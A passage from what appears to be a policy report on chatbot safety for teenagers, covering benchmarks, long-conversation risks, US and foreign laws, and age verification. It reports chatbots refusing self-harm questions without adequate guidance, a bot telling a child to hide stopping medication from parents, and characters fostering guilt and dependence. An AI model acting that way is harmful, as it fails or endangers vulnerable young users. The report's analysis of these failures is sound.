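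Some answers were bad in ways that a filter for harmful content would miss. When models didn't know they were talking to a child, 84% of their replies to questions about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. Of 65 replies to children whose parent or relative might be hurting them, a quarter recommended talking to a parent or relative without ruling out the one who might be responsible, and only 31% explicitly suggested a different adult. A fixed rule to "tell a trusted adult" can cause the same problem as an alert to Amara's father.

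An older benchmark, *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025), does include teenagers. It has 200 prompts designed to draw harmful answers, divided between ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. It uses a six-point scale to grade replies instead of just counting refusals, because a vague "I can't help with that" may only encourage a child to keep trying. Such prompts are useful for finding harmful content, but they can't show whether a teenager who never asks for anything dangerous is becoming dependent on the chatbot.

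### Why long conversations are harder

The best filter in the moderation test that Saha and colleagues cite missed about a third of risky exchanges. Those misses probably aren't independent, because a filter that doesn't recognize the slang a girl uses for self-harm may miss every exchange in which she uses it. If she had five risky exchanges, the chance that the filter would miss them all is therefore probably higher than the roughly 1 in 243 (3⁵) expected if each miss were independent.

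Even a perfect filter would do little about relational harm. If a boy and a chatbot exchange 60 messages every evening for six months, the filter could correctly rate each of the almost 11,000 messages safe, but the total should still worry his parents.

Long conversations also increase content harm. Common Sense Media warned in October 2025 that ChatGPT "becomes less safe during extended conversations", which is consistent with Liao and colleagues' results on companions. A model bases each reply on the earlier conversation, so two hours of a bleak story can make a bleak ending more likely.

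ChatGPT's break reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat rather than a user's total time. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, the institute's testers saw two reminders, both during single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none when they spread almost 400 prompts across different chats in three-hour sessions. A teenager who starts a new chat for each subject could therefore spend the whole evening on ChatGPT without seeing one. OpenAI could fix this by counting the time a user spends in all chats that day.

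Quiet Hours worked better because it blocks the whole app, and testers got around it only by changing their device's time zone. But it also blocks a teenager who wants help at two in the morning. OpenAI could reduce that risk by showing a crisis line on the screen while the app is blocked.

A company could also look for patterns over several weeks, such as use after midnight, rising daily hours or repeated statements that the user has nobody else to talk to. This would work much better for relational harm than judging each message separately, but it would mean analysing teenagers' private conversations more closely. It would also flag many teenagers who are fine. In the study of Character.AI and Replika users by Nguyen, Li and colleagues, most of the adults' conversations with signs of overreliance contained no observable harm. The first response should therefore be mild, perhaps a suggestion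 to take an evening off, and the company should alert parents only if there are signs of danger.

Changing the persona requires less surveillance. Torney and Radesky point out that teenagers can make ChatGPT's style warmer and more enthusiastic, which may increase their attachment even if the model never claims to have feelings. OpenAI could remove those two settings for under-18s without restricting what anyone talks about.

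### Are narrower modes better tested?

People who want to keep open-ended chat can reply that nobody has shown bounded dialogue to be safer for teenagers overall. The review by Saha and colleagues partly supports them, since it found few safeguards built and fewer evaluated. But 71 of its 100 studies came from a single conference on human-computer interaction, and it did not search medical or education journals, so it left out most trials of the kind that tested Woebot, Therabot and Khanmigo.

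None of those trials compared open-ended chat with a narrower mode for teenagers in distress, so they don't settle the question either. Character.AI replaced open-ended chat with Stories without publishing evidence that teenagers would be better off. OpenAI kept open-ended chat but didn't show that its alerts and reminders would work.

The reply is weaker for content harm in menu chat, because a menu that staff have read in full doesn't need to be tested with 4,000 prompts. Stories does need that kind of testing. Menus need to be tested for whether, for example, a girl with a deep cut can find the right button, and what she does if she can't.

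Companies can also set the foreseeable parts of a conversation in advance and leave the rest open. ChatGPT did not name a hotline in any of its replies to the eating disorder prompts that called for a resource, before or after the launch. A permanent help button beside the text box, leading to hotline numbers that staff have checked, would work even when the model failed to recognize a crisis. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, a tester got a request to rate ChatGPT on the App Store. Ordinary code could keep unrelated pop-ups like this out of conversations that a classifier has flagged.

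## Which laws turn on how open a chatbot's conversation is?

Lawmakers usually influence how open a chatbot's conversation is through definitions, which cover chatbots able to talk about almost anything and exempt those that can't. They have rarely told companies to replace a text box with a menu, but a company can avoid a law's duties by narrowing what its product can discuss.

### What California calls a companion

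The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

Because SB 243 uses the word "capable", a company can't avoid the law by saying it never meant to build a companion. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that SB 243 probably covers any large language model that users can prompt to act human over several turns. New York's 2025 companion law has a slightly narrower definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this definition refers to whether a chatbot keeps a user's history and starts conversations unprompted.

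SB 243 exempts three kinds of limited-purpose bot:

- bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, internal research or technical assistance
- video game bots that can reply only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct or keep up a conversation on unrelated topics
- stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship and aren't likely to provoke emotional responses

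The amendments that exempted games and smart speakers also replaced outside audits with self-reporting. The bill lost some of its supporters because of these changes, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

Companies that offer companion chatbots must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. They must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly encouraging the minor to have sex. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

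### A shopkeeper, a tutor and a story

Suppose a fantasy game has a shopkeeper who sells potions. If the shopkeeper follows a fixed script about potions, the character easily fits the game exemption and probably isn't a companion chatbot at all. If a language model writes the lines, the studio has to ensure that the shopkeeper "cannot" discuss the forbidden subjects to qualify. Instructions can make the model tend to avoid those subjects, but they can't guarantee it. A court might have to decide whether a character that discusses one of them once in 10,000 conversations still qualifies for the exemption.

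The exemption could also discourage helpful replies. If a player types that she wants to die, a shopkeeper character that answers with sympathy and a helpline number has arguably discussed self-harm, while one that ignores the message and offers her a potion hasn't. The studio could have ordinary code show a helpline outside the character's dialogue, but SB 243 gives it no reason to, because an exempt game doesn't need a suicide protocol.

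SB 243 has no exemption for homework tutors. Another law firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, notes that a chatbot's purpose affects whether it counts as a companion only if it fits an exemption. A maths tutor that will also chat about a bad day is probably covered. A tutor that only classifies answers and sends prepared hints probably isn't, because it can't meet anyone's social needs. Figueiredo's homework agent, which acts as a friend in entertainment mode, would be hard to keep outside the definition. Most tutors would lose little if they stopped acting as friends, so the law's incentive to narrow their conversation is useful here.

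A story app with branching choices, such as Character.AI's Stories, is a harder case. It might count as a video game, but a story about a girl who eats alone touches on mental health, which could disqualify the app from the exemption. The company would have a better argument under the main definition, because the app doesn't obviously sustain a relationship if users only choose branches and each story ends. That argument is weaker if the same character returns every evening and remembers the last story.

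Whether a person or a model had written the pages would make little difference to this argument. SB 243's definition fits relational harm more closely than content harm, so a company could have a model write thousands of pages that nobody has read without being covered by the law.

### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second California law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI following his suicide. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but adds much stricter protections for under-18s.

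The new law limits how a conversation can continue. From 1 July 2027, companion chatbots must have these default settings for minors:

- no memory of earlier conversations
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session
- at most two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots

Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay on if no parent has linked an account. This avoids a weakness of ordinary parental controls, which do nothing for families that never set them up. Unlike ChatGPT's break reminders, the daily limit would still apply to a teenager who starts a new chat for every subject.

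The memory rule is looser from age 16. Older teenagers may reopen past chats if the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. A company can turn on memory for them by default if it has effective controls to stop its protections from weakening. The law gives limits on "multiturn conversations" as an example. Liao and colleagues' results on longer chats support such limits.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. OpenAI supported the law, but could face legal problems under it if ChatGPT keeps inviting teenagers to keep talking when their friends are worried.

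Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the text of the law, if the threat is credible and imminent, companies may either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. They don't have to notify a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger, which would matter to a girl with an abusive father, like the hypothetical Amara.

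Another provision bars a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless it is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. A scripted therapy chatbot that met the definition of a companion would therefore face FDA regulation, which contributed to Woebot's closure, even if psychologists had written every reply.

A company can avoid most of these duties by keeping minors out. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company that identifies and excludes minors only has to check ages and publicly describe how it does so. If it admits them, it needs risk assessments, parental controls, crisis protocols and eventually independent audits. For a small company, banning minors will often be cheaper than building a safer product.

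The audit rules also favour small companies. Those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, although the other duties still apply. The exemption would cover the sort of one-person companion site that sought users after Character.AI's ban. Such sites could hardly afford an audit, but they are also the most likely to have problems that an audit would find.

Adam's Law appears to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. SB 243's three special duties to known minors apply until 1 January 2027, when Adam's Law removes them, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. Companies could stop giving minors the three-hour break reminder in the meantime, unless another law requires it. The suicide protocol remains in force throughout.

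### The GUARD Act and other American bills

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 in the United States. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Two members of the House of Representatives introduced a matching bill the same day. At the end of June, the full Senate had not yet voted on its version.

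The U.S. Senate version of the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) defines an AI chatbot as a system that accepts open-ended language or other media and gives responses that are not "fully predetermined". The bill excludes chatbots that can give only "contextualized replies" and can't respond on topics outside a narrow purpose.

This definition follows deployment modes more closely than SB 243's. A rule-based chatbot that lets children type but sends only prepared replies isn't an AI chatbot under the bill. Neither is a story app with only buttons, even if a model writes every page. Stories might count because it lets users type a premise, but Character.AI could replace the text box with a menu of premises. The bill's new criminal offences, which cover sexually explicit conversation with minors and inducing minors to harm themselves, use the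 same definition. A button-only app that generated a sexual page would fall outside those offences, though other laws might apply.

To count as an AI companion, a chatbot must also simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It can do this by showing persistent affection for the user or engaging in conversations "involving emotional disclosures", or by having a persistent persona and presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. A company would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults.

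The potion seller from the fantasy game might count as a companion if it formed a continuing relationship with players, but a studio could exclude it by limiting it to game topics. A maths tutor could use the same exclusion. A general assistant is harder to classify. If a girl types "nobody likes me" and it replies sympathetically, a regulator might call that an emotional interaction involving a disclosure. A cautious company could respond by barring teenagers or telling the assistant to change the subject. Changing the subject would keep homework help available, but the assistant would give a worse answer when she most needed a good one.

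The committee had already narrowed the bill. The original version required age checks for all AI chatbots and defined companions as those designed to encourage friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had objected that this version could cover search summaries and research tools. EFF considers the new definition better but still unclear, because many customer service systems now recognize and respond to emotions too.

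Other federal proposals would regulate companion chatbots without banning them for minors. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, would set national rules on child safety, privacy and parental controls, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A July bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

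The two chambers also disagree about broader packages on children's online safety. The House passed one by a large majority in late June. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some on chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless".

States have moved faster. In June, New York's legislature passed S 9051, which would ban companion chatbots for under-18s and allow fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill still had to go to the governor, although Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) calls it a ban. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's 2026 law instead requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, so calling a product a study aid wouldn't avoid the age check.

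### Australia, Britain, the EU and China

Other governments have mostly tried to regulate what chatbots produce or how they influence people. The table compares their approaches with the main American ones.

| Law, code or bill | What it mainly regulates | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Content and design, with exemptions for narrow bots | In force since January 2026 |
| Adam's Law | Content, design, time limits and age checks | Most duties begin July 2027 |
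| GUARD Act | Age of access, with exclusions for narrow bots | Passed committee April 2026 |
| New York's S 9051 | Age of access | Passed legislature June 2026 |
| Australia's online safety codes | Content, using age checks | Applied to AI companions from March 2026 |
| UK's Online Safety Act | Content | Covers some chatbots; government announced an extension in February 2026 |
| EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Design and effects | Applied from February 2025 |
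| China's draft rules on human-like AI | Design, time limits and use by minors | Draft published December 2025 |

Australia's codes require services to keep children away from material such as pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. An AI companion that could produce such material needs age checks or other protections. A company that filtered its companion well enough could still offer children open-ended chat, and the codes would do little to stop a child from talking to it for five hours a night.

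The UK's Online Safety Act was written mainly for search engines and services where people share content. It covers a chatbot platform if users can share characters they make or their conversations, but may not cover a private conversation between one person and one chatbot. This distinction is strange because a lonely teenager may be at more risk in a private conversation. The government plans to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to more chatbots, but that change alone would not address most relational harm, because much of it involves nothing illegal.

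The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing relational harm directly. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation if they materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether users press buttons or type freely. A cartoon character that used only approved sentences to make a six-year-old feel guilty for leaving could violate it. But a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the likelihood of significant harm, which is much harder than checking whether a company turned off notifications.

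China's draft rules cover services that simulate human personality and interact with people emotionally. They would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before a minor could use emotional companionship services, and a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly expressed an intention to commit suicide. The human takeover requirement is stricter than anything in Adam's Law and could be expensive for a service with millions of users.

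### Bans, safeguards or a duty of care

Supporters of a ban can point to evidence that companies' own protections fail. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), from California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a December 2025 letter in which 42 state attorneys general listed parents' reports about chatbots. In one report, a bot told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and to hide this from their parents. The case for a ban is even stronger for relational harm, which filters do little to prevent.

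A national ban could also cause less displacement than Character.AI's ban did, since the sites that tried to attract Character.AI's teenage users would have to check ages too. But enforcing it would mean finding and acting against dozens of small developers, some of them abroad. If enforcement reached only the best-known companies, teenagers would again have a reason to move to the least careful ones.

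California has already rejected a bill that was close to a ban. AB 1064, a 2025 bill sponsored by Common Sense Media, would have prohibited offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. No company can guarantee that an open-ended model will never do this, so a strict reading would have left children with little more than approved text. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it could unintentionally ban minors from using these products. He promised to work on a new bill, and Adam's Law followed.

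The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes both bans and mandatory age verification. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues for parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. It also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce conflicting rules that are hard to follow and don't protect children. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that the bill leaves parents no say and notes that AI companions can act as therapists, tutors and coaches.

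ITIF's point about parents is good. A parent might reasonably let a careful 17-year-old use a companion for an hour a week, which the GUARD Act would forbid and Adam's Law would allow. Its point about therapists is weaker, because Therabot's trial included only adults and staff read every reply. ITIF also relies heavily on parental controls. Adam's Law avoids much of ITIF's criticism by letting parents loosen the limits, while still protecting children whose parents never open the settings.

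Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, favours a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Its main attraction is that a company couldn't avoid responsibility by qualifying for an exemption. The game studio whose shopkeeper ignored a suicidal player would have to explain why it hadn't added a helpline. The duty would also apply to a menu that left out an obviously necessary button.

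However, companies can't easily tell in advance what counts as "reasonable". A large company can hire lawyers and run trials to show that it was careful, while a small one may remove anything that could lead to a lawsuit. Courts might also take years to settle the question, and the products would change several times in the meantime. Adam's Law combines the two approaches by requiring companies to assess and reasonably reduce risks and by setting exact limits on time and memory. That seems better than relying on either alone, since a regulator can check a two-hour limit immediately and the broader duty can cover bad designs that the legislature didn't list.

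McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. An exemption makes sense for a truly narrow product, but if a general assistant were exempt because its maker calls it a productivity tool, the law would miss the open conversation it was meant to regulate.

### Free speech

In the United States, a company could challenge a ban under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. In 2025, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company argue that its users had a right to receive it. The case settled before a higher court could review her decision, so it gives other courts little guidance.

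If courts treat chatbots' replies as protected speech, a ban for minors would be difficult to defend. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, holding that games are protected speech even though players take part in them. Companies that make companion chatbots could compare their characters with those in games. A state could reply that a game, unlike a companion chatbot, doesn't tell a particular child that it loves her or ask why she was away so long.

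Age checks have a better chance in court. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. But that case concerned sexual material that states may already keep from children, and most of what a companion chatbot writes is not sexual. The GUARD Act would require adults to prove their age before talking about their feelings with a fictional character, and EFF warns that many would stop using the service rather than give up their privacy.

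Limits on how a conversation continues may be easier to defend in court, because a two-hour cap or a ban on notifications applies regardless of what the chatbot writes. In 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's earlier law on addictive social media feeds. A rule that depends on "emotional disclosures" is more open to challenge, because it singles out conversations by what people discuss. Legislators who want a chatbot law to survive would be safer regulating the chatbot's memory, hours of use and notifications than defining which conversations are too emotional for minors.

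## Who should get the restricted mode, and when is it worth its cost?

A rule that protects minors works only if the company can tell which of its users are minors. The four main methods are asking users their age, checking a document, estimating age from a face and predicting it from behaviour. All four produce errors, and the more reliable ones usually require users to reveal more about themselves.

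### Four ways to establish age

Asking users for their birth date barely reduces their privacy, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to type a false one. It is still worth doing, because a company can believe most users who admit to being 14.

An identity document is much better evidence, as long as it belongs to the person using it. It also reveals a name, a birth date and often an address, which a thief could use if the company stored them carelessly. Many 15-year-olds and some adults have no such document.

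Face estimation needs only a selfie. Software estimates the person's age, and the company compares it with a limit. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, note that this can work without storing the photo. For NIST, the US standards agency, they tested commercial software on millions of official photographs. In results updated to August 2025, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 1.9 to 10.5 years, depending on the program and the photographs. One program was off by an average of 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 on visa photos. Accuracy also varied with sex and region of birth.

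A program can have a small average error and still be bad at keeping minors out. With a limit of 18, a program that estimated every 17-year-old to be 19 would admit all of them, while one that estimated them all to be 15 would admit none, even though both would be off by two years.

The false positive rate is more useful. NIST (2026) defines it as the share of people of a given age whom the software judges to be at least some higher age. A company can lower this rate by setting the limit well above 18, for example by asking anyone who looks under 25 for other proof of age. In May 2026 the best program in NIST's "Challenge 25" test had a false positive rate of 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, so about 17 of every 1,000 minors would pass.

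Because of this safety margin, even a perfectly accurate program would require every 18- to 24-year-old to prove their age with a document. Programs also misjudge some people over the limit as under it. For one newly tested program, Biometric Update reports error rates of 6.0% for females and 12.8% for males, which were among the lowest NIST had recorded. With that program, about twice as many men as women would need another way to prove their age.

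Sorting minors into age groups is harder. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* describes a leading program from 2024 whose average error for 13- to 16-year-olds was 1.88 years. It apparently failed to place about four in ten of them in that group (a true positive rate of 0.57). Newer programs have probably improved, but a law that gives 15- and 16-year-olds different memory settings, as Adam's Law does, needs more precision than a selfie is likely to provide. NIST also didn't test people who try to fool the camera with makeup or a disguise.

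The fourth method predicts age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals ChatGPT uses, including how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how they use it over time and the age they gave. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for minors. An adult can remove those protections by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

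OpenAI gave no error rates when it announced the system. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the software had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would mean about 12 million minors classified as adults. The figure dates from early 2026, and the software may have improved since. OpenAI was then planning an "adult mode" with erotic content. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* describes internal warnings that minors would probably get into it. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely.

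With behavioural prediction, most users don't have to provide anything extra, but the company has to analyse everyone's habits. Adults whom the software mistakes for minors lose more privacy. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* points out that they may have to provide an official ID or a selfie video. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a Reddit user who stopped using a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked to verify their face, because they worried that someone might hack or identify them. So both the restriction and the age check that enforces it can drive users away.

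### What the errors mean for 1,000 users

Suppose a companion app has 1,000 users and 100 of them are minors, about the share SiliconANGLE reported for Character.AI. Its age test catches 90% of minors and clears 95% of adults.

| | Minors | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted mode | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Open-ended chat | 10 | 855 | 865 |

A third of the people in the restricted mode are adults, even though both percentages sound good. The app has nine times as many adults as minors, so even a low error rate among adults puts many of them in the restricted mode. If half the users were minors, the same test would restrict 450 minors and only 25 adults.

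The company could let all 135 restricted users appeal with a selfie. If all 90 minors tried and the software had the 1.7% false positive rate, one or two would pass. Most of the 45 adults could get open-ended chat back, although some would need a document and others would refuse to show their faces. Appeals would not catch the ten minors the first test missed, because the company would have no reason to ask them for proof.

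To find more of those ten, the company could make the first test stricter. If the test then caught 98% of minors but cleared only 80% of adults, the company would restrict eight more minors and 135 more adults, or about 17 adults for each extra minor. That might be reasonable if the restricted mode were mild, like ChatGPT for Teens, since an adult would lose little while waiting to appeal. It would be harder to justify if the restricted mode were Character.AI's Stories, since the adult would lose nearly everything they came for.

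The company should also assume that some minors will always be in the adult version. It could forbid its characters from making users of any age feel guilty for leaving. Few adults would miss that feature, and the ten minors would get this protection without being identified.

### Why illness and crisis are harder to identify

Vulnerability is harder to verify than age, which a document can prove. A crisis may last only a few hours, and no document can prove that someone is well. People with eating disorders often hide them, sometimes even from their families.

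Users in danger are also rarer than young users. If 10 of the 1,000 users were in danger in a given week, and the company could test for danger as accurately as it tests for age, it would find nine of them and wrongly restrict about 50 other people. More than five in six of the restricted users would not have needed the restricted mode.

It isn't obvious what such a test should look for. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which parents treated a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, while experts in child development looked for patterns over time. A company that judges single messages will flag a girl who quotes a sad song, but if it waits for a pattern, it may act too late.

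Users can also learn to avoid the test, as one person interviewed by Siddals and colleagues learned to avoid safety warnings. If a girl finds that mentioning self-harm gets her a worse chatbot, she may stop mentioning it.

### By default, by choice or when danger appears

A default restriction applies to everyone in a group until someone lifts it. It works best when the group is defined by age, which a company can at least estimate, and it protects children whose problems nobody has noticed. It also restricts careful 17-year-olds who have no such problems. If only parents can lift the restriction, as with most of the settings in Adam's Law, a teenager whose parent is absent or abusive has nobody to ask for an exception.

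When users choose a restriction themselves, the company doesn't have to identify anyone. Someone recovering from anorexia could ask a chatbot never to discuss calories, and someone who stays up too late could have the app lock at eleven. This respects people's judgment about their own weaknesses, but many who would benefit won't choose a restriction, and others will cancel it when they need it. Students can easily turn off ChatGPT's Study Mode, for example. Making users wait a day before they can cancel a restriction would make it much more useful.

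A company can also turn on the restricted mode only when it detects danger. This spares most users the restrictions, but it depends on the weak tests described above, and the change can come when a user is already in distress. If a girl writes that she wants to die and the app replaces her keyboard with four buttons, she may conclude that she has said something wrong. It would be better to let her keep writing and restrict the model instead. The company could stop any role-play, show a crisis line that staff have checked, and offer to connect her with a person if one is available.

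A company can use all three approaches at once. The less reliably it detects danger, the more it should rely on protections that are already on.

### The balance per user

Even if a company could identify every minor, it would still have to decide whether a narrower mode would leave them better off. Let *d* be the share of affected users who leave for another service. The average net benefit per user is then:

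net benefit = (1 − *d*)[(harm open − harm narrow) − (value open − value narrow)] + *d*[(harm open − harm elsewhere) − (value open − value elsewhere)] − transition cost

The first part covers people who don't move to another service, who avoid some harm but also lose some value. The second part covers people who do move, and compares the old open-ended chat with whatever they use next. The transition cost is the distress and trouble caused by the change itself.

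Suppose, for illustration, that open-ended chat causes 10 units of harm per user, the narrow mode 2 and other services 18. If nobody loses any value and the transition itself does no harm, each user who stays is 8 units better off and each user who leaves for another service is 8 units worse off, so the restriction breaks even when half the users leave. If those who stay lose 3 units of value and those who leave lose none, the gain for each user who stays falls to 5, and the restriction breaks even when 5/(5 + 8), or about 38%, of users leave.

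| Illustrative case | Gain per user who stays | Loss per user who leaves | Break-even share leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value lost | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Those who stay lose 3 units of value | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| The same, with a transition cost of 1 | 5 | 8 | 31% |
| Those who stay lose 3, and harm elsewhere is 12 | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| Those who stay lose 3, and harm in open-ended chat is 6 | 1 | 12 | 8% |

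The last row applies to a company that has already made its open-ended chat safer. A narrow mode then has less harm to prevent, and users who leave for a worse service lose more. If even 8% of users leave, the benefit is gone. The case for a narrow mode is therefore weaker for a good general assistant than for a careless companion app.

Leaving can also help. If a teenager moves from a romantic companion to a general assistant with protections for her age, she may be safer, and her leaving then adds to the benefit of the restriction.

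Researchers have measured only a few of these terms. They know most about tutoring, from trials such as the Turkish experiment. For companion chatbots, tests measure how often a model gives bad replies but not how much harm users suffer, and most evidence of value comes from enthusiasts. Do and colleagues estimated part of the transition cost, but nobody knows what share of Character.AI's teenagers moved to riskier sites or how much those sites harmed them.

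A company can still use the formula to see which missing number matters most. If it expects 5% of users to leave, it would break even or better in every row of the table, so it should focus its research on what the other 95% lose. If it expects 40% to leave, it first needs to find out where they will go.

### What parents and teenagers say they want

Parents often have to judge the value of open-ended chat for their children but may not know much about it. Berkane and colleagues compared 1,489 posts from two Reddit forums for teenagers with 139 from six forums for parents. The posts, written between January 2023 and July 2026, concerned young people's use of AI for company, emotional support or role-play.

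| Share of posts that mention | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or personal advice as a use | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Sexual or other unsuitable content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues suggest that parents mostly notice what leaves a trace or stands out, such as a boy being awake at two in the morning or an explicit message in his chats. A conversation about a fight with a friend is easier to overlook. Parents also mostly respond to what they can see. In their posts, 39% described restricting use, 37% described supervising it and only 3% described using a chatbot together with the child. Some had discovered an app and deleted it. A parent who does that may also remove support she didn't know her child was getting.

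The exact percentages are uncertain. Parents tend to post when something has gone wrong, and some of their posts were about small children. The language model that classified the posts agreed only moderately with human coders on whether a post described emotional support as a benefit. Still, such errors probably don't explain a gap as large as 27% versus 5%.

In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed up to 12 invented exchanges, such as a child asking how to open a door without a key, to each of 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. Twenty parents wanted an alert when something worrying came up, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Parents of younger children were more likely to want transcripts, while parents of older ones tended to prefer alerts.

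Most of these parents also wanted more from a chatbot than a refusal. Fourteen wanted it to find out what the child meant, since a child who asks about a locked door may be planning a burglary or may be locked out in the rain. Sixteen wanted it to send the child to a parent or other human help in some situations. Nine wanted it to match its language to the child's age. One parent suggested replacing "asphyxiation" in a warning about gas stoves so that a child could understand and follow the warning.

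A menu can refer a child to a parent and use simple words, but it is limited to the questions its writers thought of. Most of what these parents wanted would be easier to provide with a script-guided model or open-ended chat with good protections. Some parents favoured banning chatbots altogether because they didn't trust them. Driscoll and colleagues think better controls could change these parents' minds, though they didn't test that in the interviews. They also didn't interview any children, who might feel differently about the transcripts.

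Some of the Reddit users Namvarpour and colleagues studied supported restrictions. One recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. Others objected that rules aimed at sexual content also took away comfort and creative writing. One said an app had helped them manage their mental health until it barred them for being a minor. The researchers inferred from the posts that the writers were probably teenagers. People who were glad to lose access may have had less reason to post.

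Teenagers also complain about sexual content they didn't ask for. In the posts Berkane and colleagues read, one teenager objected that every sweet romance quickly turned sexual. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a user whose chatbot kept using sexual language after the user said they were underage. Many parents and teenagers could therefore probably agree on a chatbot that keeps sex out of its stories and doesn't try to stop users from leaving. They would find it harder to agree on who may read the chats.

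### Deciding for people who cannot judge the risk

Adults are usually free to take risks with their own lives. Restricting someone for their own good, which philosophers call paternalism, is easiest to defend when the person doesn't understand the risk. A six-year-old who thinks a toy panda is alive can't sensibly weigh its advice against her parents', so someone else has to decide what the panda may tell her.

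Teenagers usually understand much more. In the Reddit posts, they mentioned attachment slightly more often than parents did, and they raised some risks that parents missed, such as chatbots that promote unrealistic body ideals. But understanding a risk doesn't always protect people from it. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a user who knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. In the study by Berkane and colleagues, another teenager reported a session of about 40 hours over two days without sleep or food.

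These cases justify limiting features that influence even people who know better, such as a character that acts upset when the user leaves, or sessions with no end. They are a much weaker reason to stop a 16-year-old from asking about a quarrel with her best friend. The same reasoning applies to some adults. Someone with dementia may not be able to judge a chatbot's claims, but most people with depression can, and a diagnosis alone shouldn't take away their right to choose.

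### Children's rights

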